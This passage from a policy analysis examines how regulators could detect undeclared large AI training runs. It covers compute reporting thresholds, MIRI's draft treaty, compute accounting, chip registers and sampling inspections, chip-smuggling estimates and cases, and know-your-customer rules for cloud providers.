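The American rule would have been more useful for detection. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that companies report every quarter on any training runs above the threshold planned for the next six months, so the government would have known about large runs before they began. Companies would also have had to report clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 operations a second, or roughly 100,000 H100s. That limit is high, because a cluster just below it could finish a reportable run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month. The department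 had not completed the rule when President Trump revoked the order.

Ansari argues that the order still showed compute reporting to be administratively workable. This seems too generous, since the permanent rule never took effect and, as he accepts, nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if companies had a reason to lie. He is more persuasive in his broader criticism that the European and American rules both relied on developers' own compute figures, without an independent technical way to check them.

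The state laws help even less with detection. California's requirements cover published models, safety plans and incidents, and most apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York registers companies rather than training runs. A well-known company could comply with both laws while conducting an undeclared run. A small company using rented chips might never appear in the state's records.

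### The agreement proposed by MIRI

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains a much stricter scheme. Aaron Scher and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with extinction risk from AI, published this draft treaty in 2025. Its rules do not depend on whether a model is an agent:

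| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Report, approval and monitoring |
| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Registered and moved to monitored sites |

Before a monitored run starts, the developer's government would have to give an international technical body all the training code, access to all the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Inspectors from the United States and China would both have to approve the run in writing, at the site, after checking that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. During the run, the technical body could ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if it found worrying abilities. A government that discovered an unauthorised run above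 the limits would have to stop and report it.

The draft would also stop developers from claiming an exemption after a training run. The technical body could authorise larger runs for purposes such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles or safety testing. Without this authorisation, anyone who broke the training limits would be assumed to be trying to build superintelligence, whatever they said about the model's purpose. The hypothetical law on agentic training could copy this almost directly by requiring developers to obtain an exemption before training.

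The limit on further training matters most for that law because it covers reinforcement learning. Many powerful models are already public, so the draft tries to prevent people from changing them substantially rather than from using them. By the earlier rule of thumb of 8 FLOP per parameter per token, 10^23 FLOP allows a model with 70 billion parameters about 180 billion tokens of attempts, which may be plenty for training an agent on a narrow set of tasks. The draft describes its numerical limits as best guesses that need more study.

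Governments would have 120 days to list every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents and would update the list at least every 90 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university lab. The threshold is meant to make large illegal runs impossibly slow on unregistered hardware. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but six months to reach the limit for further training.

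### Compute accounting

Once the verifier has lists of both clusters and runs, it can compare them. In compute accounting, the verifier estimates how much work a cluster did in a given period and subtracts the work that its operator declared:

unexplained FLOP = (chips × peak speed × time × utilisation) − declared FLOP

Comparing a site's declared training runs with the total computation its chips performed is the nearest equivalent to material accounting at a nuclear plant. That total is estimated from the number of chips, the length of the period and the chips' utilisation. The first two are easy to establish at a monitored site, but utilisation is much harder, and a small error in it can hide a very large run.

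A cluster of 100,000 H100s, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP a second, would perform about 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP if it ran at full speed for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. If its operator says that the chips averaged 40% of this, the declared training, inference and other work should add up to about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. If the verifier finds 40% plausible but can only measure the average to within 5 percentage points either way, the true total could be anywhere from 2.7 to 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

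At the top of this range, the cluster did 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP more than the operator declared, almost four times the European threshold and 39 times the limit in MIRI's draft. The declared runs would still appear to account for the cluster's compute. A hidden run of 10^24 FLOP would have changed the average utilisation by only 0.13 percentage points.

The unexplained amount grows in proportion to the cluster:

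| Cluster | Unexplained over 90 days if utilisation is uncertain by 5 points | If it is uncertain by 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 7.8 × 10^22 FLOP |
| 10,000 H100s | 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 100,000 H100s | 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP | 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 1,000,000 H100s | 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP | 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP |

So compute accounting might reveal a run of 10^24 FLOP on a cluster of 1,000 chips, but is very unlikely to on one of 100,000. Detection is harder still if 5 points is one standard deviation rather than a firm limit. In that case, by the statistics that nuclear inspectors use, a hidden run on the cluster of 100,000 would have to reach about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP to have a 90% chance of detection with an alarm set at two standard deviations.

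Estimating utilisation to within 5 percentage points would be an achievement. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) assumes 20% to 60% for large training runs, based on past examples. Baker and colleagues give a range from below 1% to around 90% across all kinds of work.

A verifier can narrow down how much chip time might have gone to undeclared work in three ways. The simplest is to estimate how many chip-hours the declared work should have taken if the operator did it efficiently. If the operator used many more, some of the time is unexplained. But the verifier has to choose a level of efficiency. Suppose it assumes 50% of the chips' peak performance and an honest operator manages only 35%. The declared work will then account for only 70% of the chip-hours, and the operator will appear to be hiding something. If the verifier assumes 35% instead, an operator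 that secretly reaches 50% can finish its declared work in 70% of the time and use the rest for a hidden run. On 100,000 H100s over 90 days, the spare time would be enough for about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

Baker and colleagues would set the assumed efficiency at the best level achievable in practice and offer technical help to operators who fall short. This is sensible, because operators that waste less chip time also save money. But the help would be awkward between rival states, because one would be teaching the other to train models more efficiently.

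The verifier could also estimate the number of operations from physical measurements, but chips often do more arithmetic than a training run requires. To save memory, the software may discard intermediate results and calculate them again later. If it repeats the whole forward pass, the chips do 8 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 6. A verifier who measured 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP and assumed no repetition would be unable to account for almost 8 × 10^25 of them, even at an honest cluster. A rule against such repetition would remove this error but make training considerably less efficient.

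The third approach uses power meters or other sensors to check whether the pattern of activity matches what the declared work should produce. It could be combined with the first approach, because a trick that made the chips more efficient might also change the pattern.

### Failed runs, experiments and duplicated work

Much of the work a cluster does never leads to a finished model. Machines break down, training fails and has to restart from an earlier checkpoint, and researchers abandon disappointing runs. This work still uses FLOP, so a register that listed only successful models would make every honest developer look like a violator.

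Yet if inspectors accepted failures on trust, a dishonest operator could label its hidden run a failure and claim to have deleted the model. The register would therefore need an entry for every large run, made before the run began and kept if it failed. Operators would have to save the code, the data and occasional copies of the model up to the point of failure, so that inspectors could re-run parts of the run. Storing this material would be a nuisance, but without it inspectors would have to take the operator's word for part of the balance. They should also look more closely at any operator that reported far more failures than others with similar hardware.

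Experiments are harder to register because they are numerous and small. MIRI's draft requires no report for a run below 10^22 FLOP, but a thousand experiments of 9 × 10^21 FLOP add up to 9 × 10^24. If none of them is registered, the compute left unaccounted for is enough for a serious hidden run. On monitored clusters, the operator could report a total for all its small runs and let the verifier check a random sample. The verifier would also need to know whether the runs were separate, because a developer could train one model in a thousand stages, each starting from the result of the last, and describe every stage as an experiment. Counting all the compute behind the final model, as the European guidelines do for copies of large models, would address this if the operator couldn't conceal the links between stages.

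Counting the same work twice creates the opposite error, making the declared total too high and concealing the hidden run. An operator with two clusters could enter the same run in the accounts of both. It could also claim to have trained a model twice to check the result, when it had trained it once and copied the file. The verifier needs evidence that each declared computation took place at a stated time and on particular chips, and that nobody has counted it before. Inspecting the finished models would not be enough, because two genuine runs of the same program may produce almost identical models.

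### How many models a register would cover

The number of entries depends mainly on the threshold. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected how many notable models would pass various amounts of training compute. It counted a model as notable if it was widely cited or used, very expensive, historically important or the best at something. The first with more than 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Epoch AI then combined trends in investment, hardware prices and the number of models into three scenarios:

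| Notable models above 10^26 FLOP | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| By 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The conservative scenario assumes that investment stalls after companies finish the clusters they are already building. In the aggressive scenario, the largest cluster costs about $1 trillion by 2030. Raising the threshold to 10^27 FLOP delays the growth in the number of models above it by only about a year, and the median projection still has more than 100 such models by 2030. The first models above 10^28 FLOP appear in 2027, 2028 or 2029, depending on the scenario.

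Lower thresholds already covered many more models in 2025. According to MIRI, about 30 had used more than 10^25 FLOP in training, and its draft treaty gives the number above 10^24 as 50 to 100. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 that had probably passed 10^23, but fewer than half were notable enough to be included in its projections.

Epoch AI counts only models with a new pre-training run, which is the more serious omission for a rule against agentic training. It counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. The hypothetical law would mostly concern that further training, and different people can start any number of such runs from one published model. The counts also leave out secret models, failed runs and experiments. A register that included all of these would be much longer than projected.

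Epoch AI concludes that regulators with a fixed threshold will need either more capacity or a threshold that changes over time. Raising the threshold would keep the number of entries manageable, which makes sense if the aim is to watch the few most powerful models. It doesn't work for a verifier looking for undeclared agents, because each increase also raises the size of run that an operator can legally leave off the register.

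## Counting and tracking AI chips

To rule out large undeclared clusters, inspectors would have to take stock of the world's AI chips. The balance looks like the one at a nuclear plant:

chips unaccounted for = opening stock + chips made − chips destroyed − chips found

The number of chips unaccounted for should be zero, as it should be in a store of nuclear fuel assemblies. In practice, nobody knows how many chips there were to begin with, chips pass through many hands on their way to a data centre, and a shortfall that is tiny compared with the world total is still enough for a dangerous training run.

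### From the chip factory to the scrapyard

An AI chip begins as one of many identical circuits on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, an early design for monitoring training through chips, Shavit (2023) counted fewer than two dozen plants in the world with the technology to make good AI chips. Scher and Thiergart put the number making the most advanced ones at fewer than 20. Inspectors could watch the key machines by video and count the finished wafers. They could also track sales of the lithography machines that print the circuits, since any secret factory would need them.

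Other plants then cut the wafers into individual circuits, called dies, and package them. These plants are more numerous, so Shavit wants wafers and dies to travel under secure, verifiable conditions, with the most recent holder answerable for any that go missing. This is also the one stage where chip accounts have something like measurement error, because some dies are always faulty. Suppose, for illustration, that a packaging plant receives 1,000 wafers with 60 large dies on each. If 30% of the dies are faulty but the plant reports 35%, it can hide 3,000 good ones. If these were H100 dies, they could perform about 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. To prevent this, inspectors would need to collect the rejects or watch the plant destroy them.

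A chip can be counted exactly once it is packaged and has a permanent serial number. But a server maker then installs it in a computer and sells the computer to a distributor or cloud company, which may resell it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a US Senate committee in December 2026 that smuggled computers containing Nvidia chips had reached China "from our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

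| Stage | What inspectors can count | What it should match | How chips could go missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factory | Finished wafers | Machine and material records | The factory is secret |
| Packaging plant | Good chips and rejected dies | Dies on the wafers received | The plant reports good dies as faulty |
| Server maker | Serial numbers in finished servers | Chips received | It sells to a front company |
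| Distributor or cloud company | Serial numbers received and sold | The server maker's shipments | It resells chips without reporting the sale |
| Data centre | Installed and spare chips | Reported deliveries | The owner moves chips out between inspections |
| Disposal | Destroyed chips | Chips removed from service | The owner reports working chips as scrap |

A register would need some proof that chips reported as scrapped were destroyed, ideally the dead chip with its serial number still readable. Without it, an owner of 100,000 H100s could report 1% of them as scrapped and keep running them elsewhere. Those 1,000 chips could perform 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. Shavit proposes an investigation whenever one owner claims to have lost a large number of chips or destroyed them beyond recognition.

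### What a register would record

Shavit proposes a central directory that links each chip's serial number to its current owner. Owners would have to update it whenever they resold or damaged a chip. Most buyers of these chips are data-centre companies, which should be able to manage the paperwork. Shavit would exempt individuals as long as they bought only a small fraction of the total. Scher and Thiergart would also record each chip's location, because an honest owner may have chips in several countries. They rate such a register as highly feasible and think it could start in less than a year.

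If seller and buyer must both report a sale, a mismatch between their reports identifies the batch of chips and the two companies that last handled it. This catches carelessness and fraud by one party, but not a buyer that exists only to pass chips on. Both reports of that sale would be true, and the register would still list the buyer as the owner even after it had disappeared. Smugglers already work this way, according to Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in a third country imports the chips legally, someone relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears.

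Scher and Thiergart suggest physically inspecting a random sample of chips at declared data centres, with security cameras and guarded perimeters if owners might move chips between visits. They also suggest moving AI chips into a small number of facilities, while letting the owners keep them and use them remotely. Inspectors would then travel much less, though universities and small companies might resent losing physical control of their machines.

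### Chips made before the register opened

New chips are much easier to count than existing ones because a factory can report each one before it ships. Scher and Thiergart say that millions of AI chips already exist and that, as far as they know, no one has tracked them centrally. Figures in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) imply a world stock of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The number of physical chips is different because newer ones are several times as fast as an H100.

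Manufacturers' sales records would provide a first list of chips, but they name only the first buyer, and a chip may have changed hands several times since. Governments would have to rely on owners' declarations, tips from employees and intelligence work to find chips that are no longer with their first buyer. Many older chips also lack the security features needed for remote checks, and nobody can add those features without first finding the chip.

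Honest owners need a reason to register their chips. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that it provides no service or support for illegally diverted systems (*US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports*). A regime could extend this policy to any chip its owner failed to register by a deadline, which would make unregistered chips harder to keep running and sell. A determined government could probably do its own repairs, though.

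Shavit accepts that untracked older chips set a minimum size for the runs that the system can reliably detect, and expects them to matter less as newer chips overtake them. This is right for a rule about the most advanced models, since the biggest runs will need new hardware, but under a rule with a fixed compute limit, old chips stay just as useful as long as they work. An untracked stock of 290 H100s can do 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, and better algorithms will let the same amount of compute train a more capable model.

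Scher and Thiergart want governments to start tracking chips before any treaty exists, for instance by closely following H100 resales and offering small owners tax incentives to move their chips into large data centres. Each year without a register adds another year's production to the stock inspectors would later have to trace.

### Inspecting a random sample

In Shavit's scheme, the inspector picks serial numbers from the directory at random and asks the owner to produce those chips. The inspector can visit the data centre, or the owner can send the servers to a neutral site if it doesn't want to admit outsiders. The inspector checks the serial numbers to confirm that the owner hasn't secretly sold the chips, and looks for signs of tampering. The owner should get very little warning, because with a week's notice it could fetch a chip from a hidden site, present it and take it back afterwards.

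If a register lists 1,000,000 chips and 1,000 of them are missing, inspectors must check about 3,000 chosen at random to have a 95% chance of picking at least one missing chip. Nuclear inspectors use the same sampling formula. Shavit assumes that one inspector can check at least 1,000 chips a year, so three inspectors could do this in a year.

The sample depends heavily on how many chips are missing. If they are H100s and someone uses them for a 100-day run at 40% utilisation, the numbers are:

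| Size of run (FLOP) | Chips missing from a list of 1,000,000 | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 29 | about 98,000 |
| 10^24 | 290 | about 10,300 |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | about 1,030 |
| 10^26 | 29,000 | about 100 |

For a list of 10 million chips, every figure in the last column would be ten times larger. Even so, the sampling in the top rows is demanding but not unreasonable, and sampling for the larger runs takes very little effort.

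The calculation assumes that inspectors choose each chip independently. That assumption fails if they open a server and check all eight chips inside. Thieves take whole servers, so if one chip is present the other seven probably are too. Inspectors who checked 3,000 chips by opening 375 servers would have only a 31% chance of detecting any of the 125 missing servers. They would need to check chips in nearly 3,000 separate servers to get back to 95%.

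Clerical errors also complicate inspections. If 1,000 of 1,000,000 registered chips are missing, a sample of 3,000 entries will include about three of them. If owners also mistype or fail to update 0.1% of entries, the sample will include about three of those too. Inspectors would therefore have to follow up every discrepancy until someone either produced the chip or failed to.

Inspectors could use the same visits to look for evidence of a training run if the chips kept logs. Shavit proposes that firmware, the low-level software built into a chip, save at random moments, about once every ten days, a fingerprint of the model in the chip's memory. The owner would later have to produce a training record that explains each fingerprint. Inspectors would need to check roughly 232,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching a 10^25 FLOP run anywhere in the world within 30 days of its end.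 This would require about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

Shavit's estimate assumes 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. That is equivalent to 30 million H100s, somewhat more than the world had at the end of 2025. For a run of 10^24 FLOP, the same formula gives about 2.3 million checks a year and 2,300 inspectors. The method's guarantee applies only once a run reaches twice the legal limit, because a fingerprint from the permitted first half does not prove a violation. The scheme also depends on firmware that manufacturers have not put on existing chips.

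This sampling cannot detect chips that were never registered. If the register lists 1,000,000 chips and omits another 50,000, inspectors could find every listed chip in place and still learn nothing about the 50,000. They can find those only by comparing the register with factory production or by coming across a chip whose serial number isn't listed. Baker therefore divides the verification of chip accounts into several tasks, including detecting chips on their way to undeclared sites and the sites that host them.

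### How many chips smugglers have moved

The best evidence of how many chips escape control comes from US export rules, which have restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's stock and perhaps a third of China's. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent outside China, which is generally legal.

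Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways, using simulations that repeat a calculation with many plausible values for each uncertain input. One estimate starts from indictments and press investigations, which together allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or disappeared. Epoch AI reduced this figure to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that may never have reached China. It then scaled the result up to account for undiscovered smuggling, assuming that investigators and journalists had found between 10% and 80% of the total, with a median of 25%. This gives about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

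The other estimate starts from dealers inside China. It multiplies a likely number of sellers, 38 to 150 in 2024, by a likely number of chips per seller, mostly between about 200 and 12,000 a year. It then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The median is about 700,000. Epoch AI blended the two sets of simulations, giving more weight to the diversion cases because some of them include specific quantities.

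The estimate depends most on the assumed detection rate, which is close to a guess. Epoch AI based it partly on research into tax evasion, where the authorities detect about 25%, and corporate fraud, where they detect about 33%. Its report puts the upper end of the range at 80%, but a footnote puts it at 60%. The true total is near the bottom of the interval if investigators have already found most of the smuggling, and near the top or above it if they have found a tenth.

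Two other estimates offer only weak confirmation because they aren't very independent. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security put the number at about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, and an analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter, estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. The ChinaTalk estimate and Epoch AI's count of dealers both built on the Center's estimate.

The estimate is also an imperfect guide to how well a chip register would work. The export rules never required owners to report every resale or open their data centres to random inspection, so a register that required both might lose track of far fewer chips. If China joined a treaty, its companies could also declare many of the chips they now have reason to hide. But a country building a forbidden agent would have a stronger motive to hide chips than a company that just wants cheaper computing.

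### Megaspeed and Supermicro

The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, resembles a material balance that failed to close. Epoch AI quotes Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites. With no opening stock and no reported shipments out, the balance is

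136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000 chips unaccounted for

or 37% of everything imported. Most of the missing chips seem to be recent models, so Epoch AI counts them as about 111,000 H100-equivalents, which could do 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days.

A gap in the books doesn't prove smuggling. Some of the chips may have been in storage or in transit, or Nvidia may have finished counting before the last deliveries arrived. Epoch AI's simulations allow for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted no chips. Megaspeed denies any illegal transfer and says inspections by the American and Malaysian authorities and by Nvidia found no violations, according to NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened*. Nvidia's own review in December 2025 also found no evidence of diversion, according to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*.

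Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’* reports that the US government had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 and that its agents visited the company with Singaporean police. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Huang told the Senate that this followed blocked inspections of some shipments, and that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling but was still investigating. Under a regime that treated obstruction as a violation, regulators could have acted on the blocked inspections alone.

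Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, cites Bloomberg's finding that deliveries continued after Nvidia's decision. A transfer register would have required an entry for each of those chips, whoever sold them. Megaspeed has since announced an inventory audit to account for all its restricted chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. A chip register would have made such an audit routine, and any chips still unaccounted for would have known serial numbers and a known last holder.

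The other large case concerns Supermicro, an American server maker. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged several people connected with the company, including a co-founder, with diverting servers to China. Prosecutors allege that $2.5 billion worth went to a front company that sent them on through brokers. They specify $510 million worth that reached China in April and May 2025, and claim that most of the servers ended up there. Epoch AI estimates that the full $2.5 billion worth equals about 141,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia says it knew nothing of the alleged scheme.

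Prosecutors allege in the indictment that the front company did not have the capacity to store or use the number of servers it was buying. A verifier with a chip register could compare purchases with capacity in the same way, without a site visit. If a buyer reports 50,000 new chips but has no building with enough power to run them, the verifier should question the purchase before the next shipment leaves.

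Inspecting a delivery once is not enough, because the chips could be moved afterwards. Epoch AI's list of alleged smuggling includes 2,400 chips from a $120 million order. According to the broker who arranged it, the order was so large that Nvidia had to send staff to make sure the equipment was properly installed. Their visit could show only where the chips were that day.

### What a small inventory error allows

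If governments lost track of only 1% of the world's 22 million H100-equivalents, they would be doing much better than the export controls have. But those 220,000 H100-equivalents, running at 40% utilisation for 100 days, could still do roughly 7.6 × 10^26 FLOP, more than seven times the threshold in the Californian and New York laws. The 660,000 that Epoch AI thinks smugglers moved could do about 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP under the same assumptions.

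Those totals overstate what any one violator could do, because the missing chips would belong to many different owners. But a violator doesn't need many of them. A 100-day run of 10^25 FLOP takes 2,900 H100s, or one in every 7,600 H100-equivalents in the world, and a run of 10^24 FLOP takes one in 76,000. An inventory of 22 million chips that are spread across dozens of countries and constantly being moved is unlikely to be that accurate.

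A world total therefore can't rule out a run of 10^24 FLOP, and probably can't rule out one of 10^25. It can still make a very large hidden cluster hard to assemble. Collecting 29,000 missing H100s for a run of 10^26 FLOP means buying from many smugglers or arranging one very large diversion. Both leave evidence with sellers, shippers and banks. The Megaspeed case suggests that a gap of this size attracts attention, although the case became public only after the chips had been imported.

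### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Chips could also report where they are. In the method Transformer describes, a trusted server at a known location sends a signal to a chip, which replies with proof of its identity. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server sending the signal, the chip must be within 1,000 km. A slow reply is less informative because the network may be congested. Engineers have demonstrated the technique on H100s.

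Scher and Thiergart worry that an owner could extract the secret key a chip uses to prove its identity, which would let another computer near the server answer in the chip's place. They doubt that existing chips would withstand an attack by a capable government and expect better ones to take at least two years. Location checks would also miss any chip kept off the network, though inspectors would have a reason to visit if a registered chip stopped replying.

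The US Congress has been considering a related measure, the Chip Security Act, since May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026. Accounts of its content differ. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which follows a press release from the bill's supporters, describes mandatory location verification. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the committee's version does not force manufacturers to add tracking technology or a remote off-switch and instead accepts some existing business practices. That version would give the Commerce Department a year to write rules for reporting unauthorised chip movements and changes of end user. This reporting duty would be the closest thing in American law to a transfer register.

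The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. The Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, but the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quotes the head of an advocacy group who saw up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass. The Senate has separately passed a bill to pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of any fines resulting from their tips on chip smuggling, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Such tips might prove as useful to a register as the tracking technology, because employees of a front company know things that can't be learned from serial numbers.

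Chipmakers dislike the Chip Security Act. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman, quotes the Semiconductor Industry Association calling the required mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". It also argues that cost and uncertainty will drive foreign buyers to other suppliers, as happened when strict American satellite rules encouraged foreign firms to build satellites without American parts. The technical complaint is fair for now, at least for mechanisms that must withstand government adversaries, but it is weaker against a bill that accepts existing business practices.

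The warning about buyers is more serious for a worldwide chip count. According to the Townhall piece, Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. A register under American law would include none of them. If Huawei's share of world production grows, an American register will cover less of the world's supply, and a full count will depend more on a Chinese register.

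## Customer checks and usage records at cloud providers

Inspectors could find every registered chip where it should be and still not know who was using it. Suppose a company in Singapore owns 10,000 H100s, has declared all of them, and rents 290 to a customer abroad. The customer can complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in 100 days without owning, moving or hiding any chips, and the chip register stays correct the whole time.

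For years, American export controls generally did not cover rented computing power. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that the controls apply to exports of goods, software and technology. A customer who only rents computing power generally receives none of these. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips apparently could rent them in other countries, while Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers. (BIS is the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls.)

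### What a provider would check

The usual proposal is to copy banks' "know your customer" rules. Before renting out a large number of chips, the provider would establish who the customer is. For a company, this means a registered name, an address, the people in charge and a means of payment. According to *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026), cloud providers already hold names, billing addresses, card details and access times.

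The provider would then look for the beneficial owner, meaning the person or company that ultimately owns or controls the customer. This is harder because a shell company can have genuine papers, and two customers with different names may belong to the same person. Chip smugglers already use short-lived shell companies, so people renting chips for an illegal run probably would too.

Once the customer starts work, the provider keeps records. Ansari considers this possible today because providers already record chip type, hours used, network layout and power draw for billing and fraud detection.

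The law would also need a reporting trigger. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which providers count each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fractions of the legal limit, without looking at the customer's data or code. At 40% utilisation, 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 H100-hours, so a provider might issue its first warning at 175,000, a quarter of that.

Chip-hours are more informative for one customer than for a whole data centre. A verifier accounting for 100,000 H100s can miss a run of 10^24 FLOP because of a tiny error in estimated utilisation, but a customer's billed chip-hours put a firm upper limit on the computation that customer could have done. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 280,000 H100-hours even at full speed, so if a customer has used fewer, the provider can rule out that the customer did a run of that size on its machines.

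Finally, the provider must be able to refuse service. It might turn away a customer that won't name its owners, or stop a job that passes the limit without a declaration. It should also tell the regulator when it does either, because, as Ansari points out, a customer that one provider refuses can split its work among others.

These steps give the verifier a name, a date and an amount of chip time to compare with the register of declared runs, but they do not show whether the customer is training an agent.

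### What bank reporting suggests about false alarms

Banks have followed similar rules for decades. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 and any activity that looks suspicious. They file millions of reports a year, and most never lead to a prosecution. A bank risks a fine for failing to report something but rarely for reporting too much, so it has a strong incentive to report when in doubt.

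Cloud providers would file far fewer reports, but most of those would probably be false alarms too. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 customers a year rent enough chip time to warrant a check, and five of them are hiding a training run. If the check flags 90% of violators and 1% of honest customers, the regulator receives about 105 reports, of which four or five are genuine. If it instead flags 5% of honest customers, fewer than one report in 100 is genuine.

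A regulator with a register of declared runs could compare each flagged job with the declarations and quickly close the cases that match. Banks have no comparable list of all lawful payments. The regulator would still have to look into large inference jobs, unregistered experiments and clerical mistakes.

The number of reports would also depend heavily on the limit. At an assumed price of $2 per H100-hour, a training run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $1.4 million and one of 10^23 FLOP about $140,000. Many more companies and universities can afford the smaller run, and most will have ordinary reasons for renting that many chips.

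### American rules for cloud providers

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed customer checks for infrastructure as a service, meaning rented computing resources on which customers run software they choose. US providers and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identities of foreign customers and their beneficial owners, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2024). They would have had a year to set up a programme for this. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks (Mondaq, 2024). The Secretary of Commerce could have banned customers from particular countries or set conditions on them, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024).

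i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, objected that the proposal had no coherent scope and gave too little guidance on what an adequate programme would involve. The complaint about scope seems fair. The definition covered storage and even free trials, according to Cozen O'Connor's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes a New KYC Rule* (2024), so providers would have had to identify many customers who could never train a large model. A chip-hour trigger would have avoided most of that work. For finding undeclared runs, though, the bigger weakness was that the proposal covered only foreign customers. An American company could have rented any number of chips without appearing in a report.

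Commerce stopped taking comments in April 2024 and has apparently never finished the rule. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, an entry in a database of technology regulation, lists the rule's status as "processing consultation", dated 29 April 2024. In January 2025, President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind the proposal.

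Congress has been working on a different measure, the Remote Access Security Act. It would let Commerce control remote access to restricted chips as well as their shipment, but would leave the department to decide which chips, countries and uses to cover. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The Senate had not passed it by mid-November, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. The same article reports that Nvidia will no longer sell to buyers that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies.

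*Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that the Senate's text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by the start of December, lawmakers were trying to add several chip measures to the annual defence bill, including one that would permanently bar China from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely.

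A weaker bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Voluntary reporting might help honest providers, but a provider that depends on a suspicious customer's money is unlikely to report that customer.

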